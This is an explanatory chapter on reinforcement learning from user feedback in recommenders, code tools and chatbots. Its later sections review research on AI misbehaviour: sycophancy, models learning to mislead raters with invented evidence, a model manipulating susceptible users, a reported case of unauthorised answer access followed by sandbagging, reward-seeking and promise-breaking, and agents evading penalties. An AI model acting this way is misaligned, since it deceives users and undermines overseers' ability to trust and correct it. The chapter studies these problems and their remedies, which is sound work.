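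Chen and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights, the ratios of new to old probabilities. YouTube couldn't record the old probabilities, so they trained a second output layer to estimate them. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later recommendations, but that would make the updates very noisy. They kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at e³, or about 20.

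The system also had to fill a whole page. The researchers assumed that a user interacts with at most one video per page, and that a video's return doesn't depend on the others shown. If the policy draws K videos, one with probability π appears on the page with probability

α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

Training on α instead of π multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, this factor is 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1%, 0.56 at 20% and almost 0 at 50%. Once a video is likely to appear, training stops raising its probability, which leaves more probability for other videos.

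In live tests, this page-level correction raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. An earlier test of the importance weights alone had found no significant change in viewing time but 0.53% more videos viewed. Chen and colleagues took this result as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, but it could also mean that people gave up on more videos, and we can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right.

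### SlateQ

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, applied Q-learning to the same site. A slate is the set of videos on a page, and there are far too many possible slates to learn a Q-value for each. Their method, SlateQ, learns one value per video and combines them:

Q(s,A) = Σ P(i|s,A) Q̄(s,i)

Here P(i|s,A) is the probability that the user picks video i from slate A, and Q̄(s,i) is the expected return once the user has picked it. The formula requires that the user picks at most one video and that what happens next depends only on that choice. Unlike the REINFORCE recommender, SlateQ accounts for how videos on a page compete for clicks.

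Suppose a documentary leads to 10 minutes of viewing, a sensational clip to 4, and leaving the site to 0. The user is as likely to leave as to pick the documentary, and three times as likely to pick the clip as the documentary. A page with only the documentary is worth ½ × 10 = 5 minutes. Adding the clip raises the chance of a click from 50% to 80% but lowers the page's value to (3 × 4 + 1 × 10)/5 = 4.4 minutes.

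In a simulation, the best version of Q-learning achieved an average return of 174.6, compared with 172.1 for the best version of Sarsa and 166.3 for a system that considered only immediate engagement. But Q-learning's advantage shrank when the simulated users chose videos differently from how SlateQ assumed, and one version scored slightly lower than Sarsa, 166.5 to 166.8. Ie and colleagues explain that Q-learning had used the wrong model of user choice to find the best slate during training. Taking the maximum favored slates whose values were too high because of this error, just as it favors overestimated Q-values.

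The live experiment on YouTube's homepage used the Sarsa version, so it didn't test Q-learning's maximization over actions on real users. The Sarsa version improved engagement consistently over three weeks.

| | REINFORCE recommender | SlateQ |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Nominate candidates from millions of videos | Rank hundreds of candidates |
| Effect of other videos on the page | None on a video's return | They affect which video the user picks |
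| Horizon | 4–10 hours | A set number of days, with later visits discounted by elapsed time |
| Live comparison | Earlier version of the same recommender | Ranker trained on immediate engagement |
| Live result | 0.85% more viewing time from the page-level correction | Significantly more engagement |

The two systems did different jobs and had different baselines, so these results don't show which family is better for recommendation.

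### What recommenders use now

YouTube still uses value learning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that the ranking model estimates Q-values for a reward based on what users do within a session. This reward is only a proxy for long-term satisfaction, and a model can get better at predicting a poor proxy while satisfaction falls. Agents based on Google's Gemini models now write new reward definitions, which YouTube then tests in live experiments over days or weeks.

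Other companies use policy gradients. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender for the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which has 400 million daily users on its two main feeds. The system scores videos by watch time, adjusted for their length, and rewards the top quarter. It penalises videos that users explicitly dislike. An ordinary policy gradient can become unstable when it keeps lowering the probability of recommending a disliked video that is already unlikely to be shown, so OneRec-V2 makes the update smaller as that probability falls.

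When this system's model learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older recommender had chosen, watch time on the main app rose by 1.1% but comments fell by 5.0%. With the same amount of data, some of it from the new model's own recommendations, watch time rose by 0.6% and comments rose by 6.4%.

The choice of reward mattered too. Training on watch time increased time spent in the main app by 0.30% and comments by 0.9%. Training on a reward model that combined several goals increased time spent by 0.27% and comments by 15.5%. In a separate test where the new recommender handled every request, views of new videos with little history fell by 45% on the main app, which left fewer chances for users to give feedback on those videos.

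A better score from a reward model doesn't guarantee that users will respond. In a test described in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), GRPO improved some reward-model scores but didn't significantly change engagement. A version that limited updates where the reward model seemed unreliable increased the time people spent by 0.23%, although it was tested in a different period. *GenRec* (2026) reports a clearer benefit at the Chinese retailer JD. A recommender without reinforcement learning raised purchases by 7.3%, and adding a variant of GRPO brought the gain to 8.7%. JD has since fully deployed that version.

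Using reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a recommender far-sighted. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note that the original OneRec learned to agree with a reward model rather than to maximise long-term reward. They extended the 2018 YouTube method to include the probability ratios for several later recommendations. Their version achieved a higher estimated reward per music session than next-song prediction did, but this result comes only from recorded data and a learned model of how listeners would respond.

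### Code completion at Cursor

Feedback is clearer in a code editor than on a video site, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor Tab, a model in Cursor's editor, predicts the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model with a policy gradient.

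In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower this threshold to 10%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

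A myopic Q-learning agent would reach the same decision by estimating the suggestion's value and comparing it with 0. Another option is a separate filter, like the one GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used in 2022 to hide suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor chose a policy gradient so that the model itself would stop producing poor suggestions, using what it had already learned about code. However, each update needs fresh data from users, and releasing a new version and collecting that data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

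The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures cover the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

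Programmers often accept a suggestion before running the code, and may rewrite it a minute later. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained on the code that remained when the programmer moved on. A language model shortened this code to the length of a single suggestion, and the completion model learned to reproduce it through supervised training. Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions accepted at the technology company Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

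Echo also had to learn when to suggest nothing, but too many empty examples made the model suggest too little. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind isn't always good, because it may be a quick workaround.

### A coding agent that learned to avoid penalties

Cursor's agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

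The speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues explain that users' responses are so noisy that training needs large batches even with fresh data. Older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures about its own product without giving sample sizes or margins of error. They also measure user reactions similar to those that can be used as the reward, so they are weak evidence that the code itself got better.

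Training also produced two unwanted behaviours, both because of what counted as a reward of 0. Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so the model began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose the agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time, for a reward of +1, and otherwise gets −1. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while an attempt discarded because of a broken call in effect earns 0. Plain REINFORCE never updates on the broken call, but each failed attempt makes genuine attempts less probable and so makes the broken call more probable. In Q-learning with a table that starts at 0, the broken call would keep its value of 0, and the value of a genuine attempt would soon fall below that. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

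The other unwanted behaviour was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead. With the same rewards of +1 and −1, asking has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor Tab deliberately uses such a threshold, since showing nothing is often the right choice. But a person who asks an agent to change a program usually wants the change. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring how often the agent edited code, and changed the reward before the editing rate collapsed.

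One general remedy is to judge each action by the result of the whole conversation. If a question raises the chance of a successful edit from 40% to 70%, the expected return rises from −0.2 to +0.4, ignoring discounting. A pointless question leaves the expected return at −0.2, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because they notice when the agent doesn't help. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less convincing when users like the behaviour that causes the problem.

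### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

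The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.74. If they make up 50%, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.80. Q-learning and policy gradients would both train a model toward flattery under the second reward. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it said early on that other changes, such as those involving memory and newer training data, may also have contributed.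 The episode therefore doesn't show how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

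Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow problems with a model's behavior to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases.

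### Learning from follow-up messages

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with a response, which a thumbs-down doesn't. If someone asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting a full sentence, the complaint shows which words were unnecessary. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages without turning them into a score.

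Their method, called SDPO, shows the model the original request together with the user's follow-up message o. It then calculates how probable each token yᵢ of the old answer would have been with that knowledge:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ|x,o,y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ|x,y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer. A token whose probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1 has an advantage of −1.39, and one whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has an advantage of +0.92. A policy gradient uses these per-token advantages. As with feedback in COACH, the signal depends on the model's current behaviour. Once the model already writes formally, a request for formal language changes its probabilities very little.

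The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
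| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data weren't ideal, because older OpenAI models had written the answers and their token probabilities weren't available for importance weights. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Training it with SDPO on the same conversations instead raised the score to 46.1, so the follow-up messages helped.

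The method learns nothing from a conversation that ends after one answer, as about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the selected dataset did. These users may have left satisfied or given up. Treating their silence as missing data avoids choosing a reward for it, but the model then learns only from people who wrote back.

Related methods from 2026 have not yet been shown to work with live users. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an automated judge criticise a model's first answer, then trained the model to produce the revised answer on its first attempt. They compared each revision's reward with the average reward for first attempts. If 25% of first attempts succeed and every revision does, each revision has an advantage of +0.75. If the revisions were compared with each other instead, the advantage would be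 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The method beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, maths and creative writing.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model write down lessons from its own experience, then trained it to act on them without seeing the notes. Repeating this improved its results in two text-based games, where the feedback came from the game, not a person.

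SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, judges preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When another simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a model would learn just as readily from someone who rewards misleading answers or deliberately steers it towards unsafe behaviour, because the method can't distinguish harmful from helpful feedback.

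## When the agent learns to influence the person judging it

If the reward is a person's approval, an agent can earn more of it by doing the task better or by changing how the person judges the result. Suppose a chatbot answers 20% of hard questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 70% of wrong ones that are well argued. If all its wrong answers are plainly wrong, the chatbot earns approval 42% of the time. Doubling the share of questions it answers correctly would raise this to 54%, but arguing well for its wrong answers would raise it to 74%. Because the reward records only approval, Q-learning and policy gradients both favour the second change, which is probably also easier to learn.

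An agent can influence a person's judgement by three routes, which differ in when they pay off:

| Route | What the agent exploits or changes | When it pays off | Does γ = 0 prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing | What the person already likes to hear | In the same judgement | No |
| Misleading | What the person believes about the answer | Usually in the same judgement | Only if the deception takes several steps to prepare |
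| Changing later wants | The tastes or opinions behind future judgements | In later judgements | Usually |

### Pleasing the rater

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots. When a user questioned a correct answer, one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, another model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The chatbots also praised a text more if the user claimed to like it.

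To find out whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. They then gave a reward model a set of common misconceptions, each with a sycophantic reply and a truthful one. The reward model preferred the sycophantic reply 95% of the time when the truthful reply merely contradicted the user. When the truthful reply also explained the error, the model preferred the sycophantic reply less often, but still almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters chose the sycophantic reply for more than a third of the hardest misconceptions.

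How much a model gains from flattery therefore depends on what else it can write. If it can explain a person's error clearly, it gains less by agreeing with the error.

Even a slight bias in raters can produce a strongly biased model. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of 0.2. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e², so a model that flattered half the time before this training will do so 88% of the time afterwards. With β = 0.5, it will do so 60% of the time. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia of Harvard University formally analysed this amplification in 2026 and derived a correction that penalises unwarranted agreement in the reward.

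Human feedback isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that their model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that only some kinds increased during it.

Later measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on how it is defined. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported it in 58% of cases in maths and medicine. But that figure includes the 44% of cases in which the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one under pressure from the user. The model gave up a right answer, which is more worrying, in only 15% of cases.

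People don't always reward flattery either. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, sycophantic answers lowered participants' trust in the assistant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite among 1,604 people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. The results probably differ because Carro's participants could check the answers, whereas people can't look up who was right in a personal conflict.

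Developers can reduce the kinds of sycophancy they know how to measure. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy. The best methods worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. Such work relies on benchmarks that separate sycophantic answers from good ones, so it helps less when the rater can't tell them apart.

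### Misleading the rater

A rater who can't fully check an answer has to judge how good it seems. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed raters who see only part of what an agent does. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback must produce at least one of two faults. The agent may make its work look better than it is, for instance by hiding error messages, or it may waste effort showing the rater that the work is good.

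Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in an experiment with people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with PPO on two tasks, answering questions about a long text and writing programs. Human evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often evaluators approved a wrong one:

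| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval but did not make the models better at the tasks. Nobody had asked the models to deceive. On the reading task, they learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs they wrote became harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that an evaluator had time to write. A detector that worked on models deliberately trained to deceive didn't work on these models.

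The evaluators had little time, and the small models often couldn't solve the tasks. Both conditions increase the reward for persuasion. In the chatbot example, a bot that already solves 90% of the questions would gain only 4 percentage points by arguing persuasively for its wrong answers. But more capable models also get harder tasks, and raters don't get more time to judge them.

More recent models have sometimes hidden how they reached a result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately made its solution worse before submitting it because a perfect score might look suspicious.

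### Finding the users who can be swayed

An agent that learns from users can also learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They designed some of these users to reward harmful replies. The users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky behaviour, or answers to political questions. In one widely reported conversation, the trained model encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week.

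In another experiment, only 2% of users would reward manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving well with almost everyone else.

The other 98% of users offer little protection if the model can learn to manipulate only the susceptible ones. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the average rating from 0.5 to 0.9 among susceptible users and lowers it to 0.1 among the others. A model that manipulated everyone would lower its average rating by 0.38. If it can tell the groups apart, it gains 0.4 in each conversation with a susceptible user and loses nothing elsewhere. Q-learning would learn a separate value of the reply for each kind of user, and a policy gradient would make the reply more probable only after prompts that suggest a susceptible user. The overall average would then rise by 0.008, which a company would hardly notice.

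The researchers tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data and having a second language model veto harmful conversations. These remedies helped in some cases and backfired in others, where the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose their weaknesses, so the study doesn't show how many real people a chatbot could sway or how quickly it would find them. The rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 showed that ratings from real users can favour flattery across a whole product, which is a different problem from singling out a few people. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2026 that assistants which adapt to a person over repeated sessions can become more sycophantic, which is some evidence that chatbots could target individuals.

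### Changing what people will want

The third route takes longer. Suppose a news app can show a user balanced articles, which earn 0.5 per session. It can instead show inflammatory ones, which earn only 0.4 in the first session but leave the user more partisan, so that every later session earns 0.8. The second plan has the higher return if

0.4 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ)

which holds for any γ above 0.25. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning and policy gradients would both learn to show inflammatory articles, and with γ = 0 both would choose balanced ones. The planning horizon matters more here than the family of algorithm.

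The horizon must also be long enough to include the change in the person's opinion. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender counted rewards only hours ahead, so it could hardly have received credit for a shift that took weeks. SlateQ has a longer horizon, so it could more easily receive credit for slow shifts.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) demonstrated the effect with Q-learning. The recommender chose political content for simulated users whose opinions shifted with what they saw. It consistently learned to polarise users first and then serve content that suited their new opinions, because polarised users were easier to please. The simulation assumed that recommendations change opinions, so the experiment shows that Q-learning can exploit this influence, but not how strong the influence is in practice.

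Studies of real users suggest that changing what a feed shows has little effect on political attitudes over short periods. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered the number of posts expressing hostility between parties in the feeds of 1,256 people on the social network X. Within ten days, feelings about the other party had moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Neither study involved an agent that was learning to change opinions. A 2-point shift is small for one person, but across millions of users it could increase an algorithm's reward.

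Setting γ to 0 doesn't always make a system myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced shifts are changes that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. In a simplified version of their test, an agent can invest at each step, which lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A myopic agent should never invest, but Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes did.

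One likely reason is that greedy Q-learning repeats the same action many times in a row. Suppose each action repeats the previous one with probability ρ, and the agent doesn't observe its previous action. Investing then earns ρ − 0.5 on average, since it usually follows another investment, while not investing earns 1 − ρ. If ρ is above 0.75, investing looks better, even though it always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, avoids this problem as long as its policy changes slowly, because it samples each action afresh and the previous action doesn't predict the current one.

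Population-based training caused failure more reliably. This method trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Over ten steps, a learner that always invests earns −0.5 once and then 0.5 nine times, for a total of 4, while one that never invests earns 0. The method therefore copies the investor, even though every learner has γ = 0. In a simulated recommender, population-based training also changed the users more.

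Companies do something similar when they compare versions of a product by how much people use each one over several weeks and keep the most used version. Each version may have learned only from immediate clicks, but selecting versions this way favors any lasting effect on users that increases use.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any change the first one made. This worked in their tests. For a chatbot, it would mean passing users between separately trained models, which is awkward if people expect an assistant to remember them.

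It's also hard to say which influence is wrong, because a good teacher changes what students want too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what an agent should optimise when people's preferences can change. Each either permits undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. An agent that optimises for the person's original preferences may resist growth that the person welcomes, while one that optimises for the later preferences can steer the person towards whichever are easiest to satisfy.

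### Models that act on what they expect the grader to reward

An agent can learn to please its judge without a concept of a judge, just as the cart can learn to move right without a concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether language models form such a concept and act on it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model may learn a trick for skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

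*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's article about the study, gives a simple example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

Statements in a prompt are an unreliable way to measure the tendency, because a capable model may recognise the set-up as a test and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. The researchers instead wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and papers, about what different parties prefer, and changed the model's beliefs by training it to predict the text. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

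A single set of documents would have been ambiguous. If a model reads that graders like a certain style of code and then adopts it, it may have concluded that users like it too. So the researchers made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents the grader preferred style f and another party, D, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed. The measure is

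gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents.

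A second experiment was about honesty. To finish a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then use it. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other reversed this:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | When the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
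|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report showed the same pattern. The 9% result would look like good behaviour in an ordinary evaluation, but it depended almost entirely on what the model had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users still scored as leaning slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained some models to cheat on programming tests, and these showed larger gaps than the originals. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another.

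The growth over training was measured in a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The models may really differ. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

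Any real difference may come from the variety of tasks in training. Predicting what a grader wants helps on almost any task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind of test. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out rare.

None of this is direct evidence about human graders. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, and people appeared only as users, whose wishes the late checkpoints tended to override. Schoen, a co-author of the study, agrees that the grader in models' reasoning can't be identified with an actual person or, apparently, any other human authority. Højmark and colleagues think a chatbot trained on human preferences might be most aware of its grader in conversation, but they tested only coding. They note that their method could also measure other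 tendencies. To study human feedback, a researcher could write documents in which raters prefer one kind of answer but users benefit from another.

### Why a trait becomes more common

To prevent such tendencies, developers need to know which parts of training strengthen them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training pipelines. The framework is meant to provide measurements in place of arguments about what training ought to do.

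A simpler calculation, separate from Apollo's, shows what such a pressure looks like when people supply the reward. Ye and Benton's approximation for the change in true reward also works for any trait. If a share p of answers flatter the user, and flattering answers score d more than the rest on average, then one small policy gradient step changes the share by about

Δp ≈ ηp(1 − p)d

where η is the step size. With p = 10%, d = 0.5 and η = 0.1, flattery becomes 0.45 percentage points more common. If d stays the same, it takes about 44 steps to reach 50%. A trait that never occurs has p = 0 and can't grow, and one that raters can't detect has no effect on d unless it goes along with something they like.

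With human raters, d can change over time. It may fall as people tire of flattery, just as Cobot's users tired of their favourite actions, or rise as the model learns to flatter more skilfully. It also differs from person to person, so the formula has to apply separately to each group the model can recognise. Apollo's framework is relevant to human feedback because it concerns which pressures make a trait spread, whoever supplies the reward. But it isn't evidence that people's approval favours any particular trait.

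### Far-sighted approval for a myopic learner

If influence takes several steps to pay off, one remedy is not to reward the early steps for what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, does this while trying to keep some foresight. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of the full return, each action earns

rₜ + hₜ

where hₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without waiting to see the outcome. The learner is myopic, like TAMER, and the overseer does the planning.

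In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Suppose programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the final result, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, that step earns only the overseer's approval. If the approval is 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, the model learns to write thorough tests and still learns to write programs that pass them.

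Ordinary training led to easy tests in the experiment, and MONA avoided this. Without requiring the researchers to detect the hacking, MONA also prevented multi-step reward hacking in a loan application task, where a model could pass on a sensitive attribute in coded form, and in a small grid, where an agent could block a camera before misbehaving.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognise as good. If the reward is correct, ordinary reinforcement learning will do better. MONA also doesn't prevent a single flattering or misleading answer, because such an answer earns approval immediately. The approval also has to remain a forecast. If the overseer instead learns from experience which actions tend to be followed by high reward, and approves those, the approval becomes a Q-value and the agent is again optimising over a long horizon.

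### Judging later, or with help

A misleading answer often stops looking good once its consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore have raters judge an answer after seeing what it led to. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a feature the product lacks. Right after the conversation, the customer might rate an honest reply 0.5 and a false promise 0.9. After the purchase, the ratings might be 0.6 and 0.1, so training on these later ratings would favor the honest reply instead of the false promise.

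Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate them. With both PPO and DPO, models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings. Human participants were also more satisfied with them. The approach is limited by the simulation, which can't reveal harms that nobody thought to include.

If users judged the agent by real outcomes, the choice of algorithm would matter again. A user may need weeks to judge a purchase, and by then the policy has changed many times, which favours off-policy methods. Judging in hindsight also does not protect against an agent that changes the user's opinions, because the user may later approve of whatever changed them.

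Another approach is to make checking easier. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to write critiques of code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it found more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone, but involving people brings back some of the labour the critic was meant to save.

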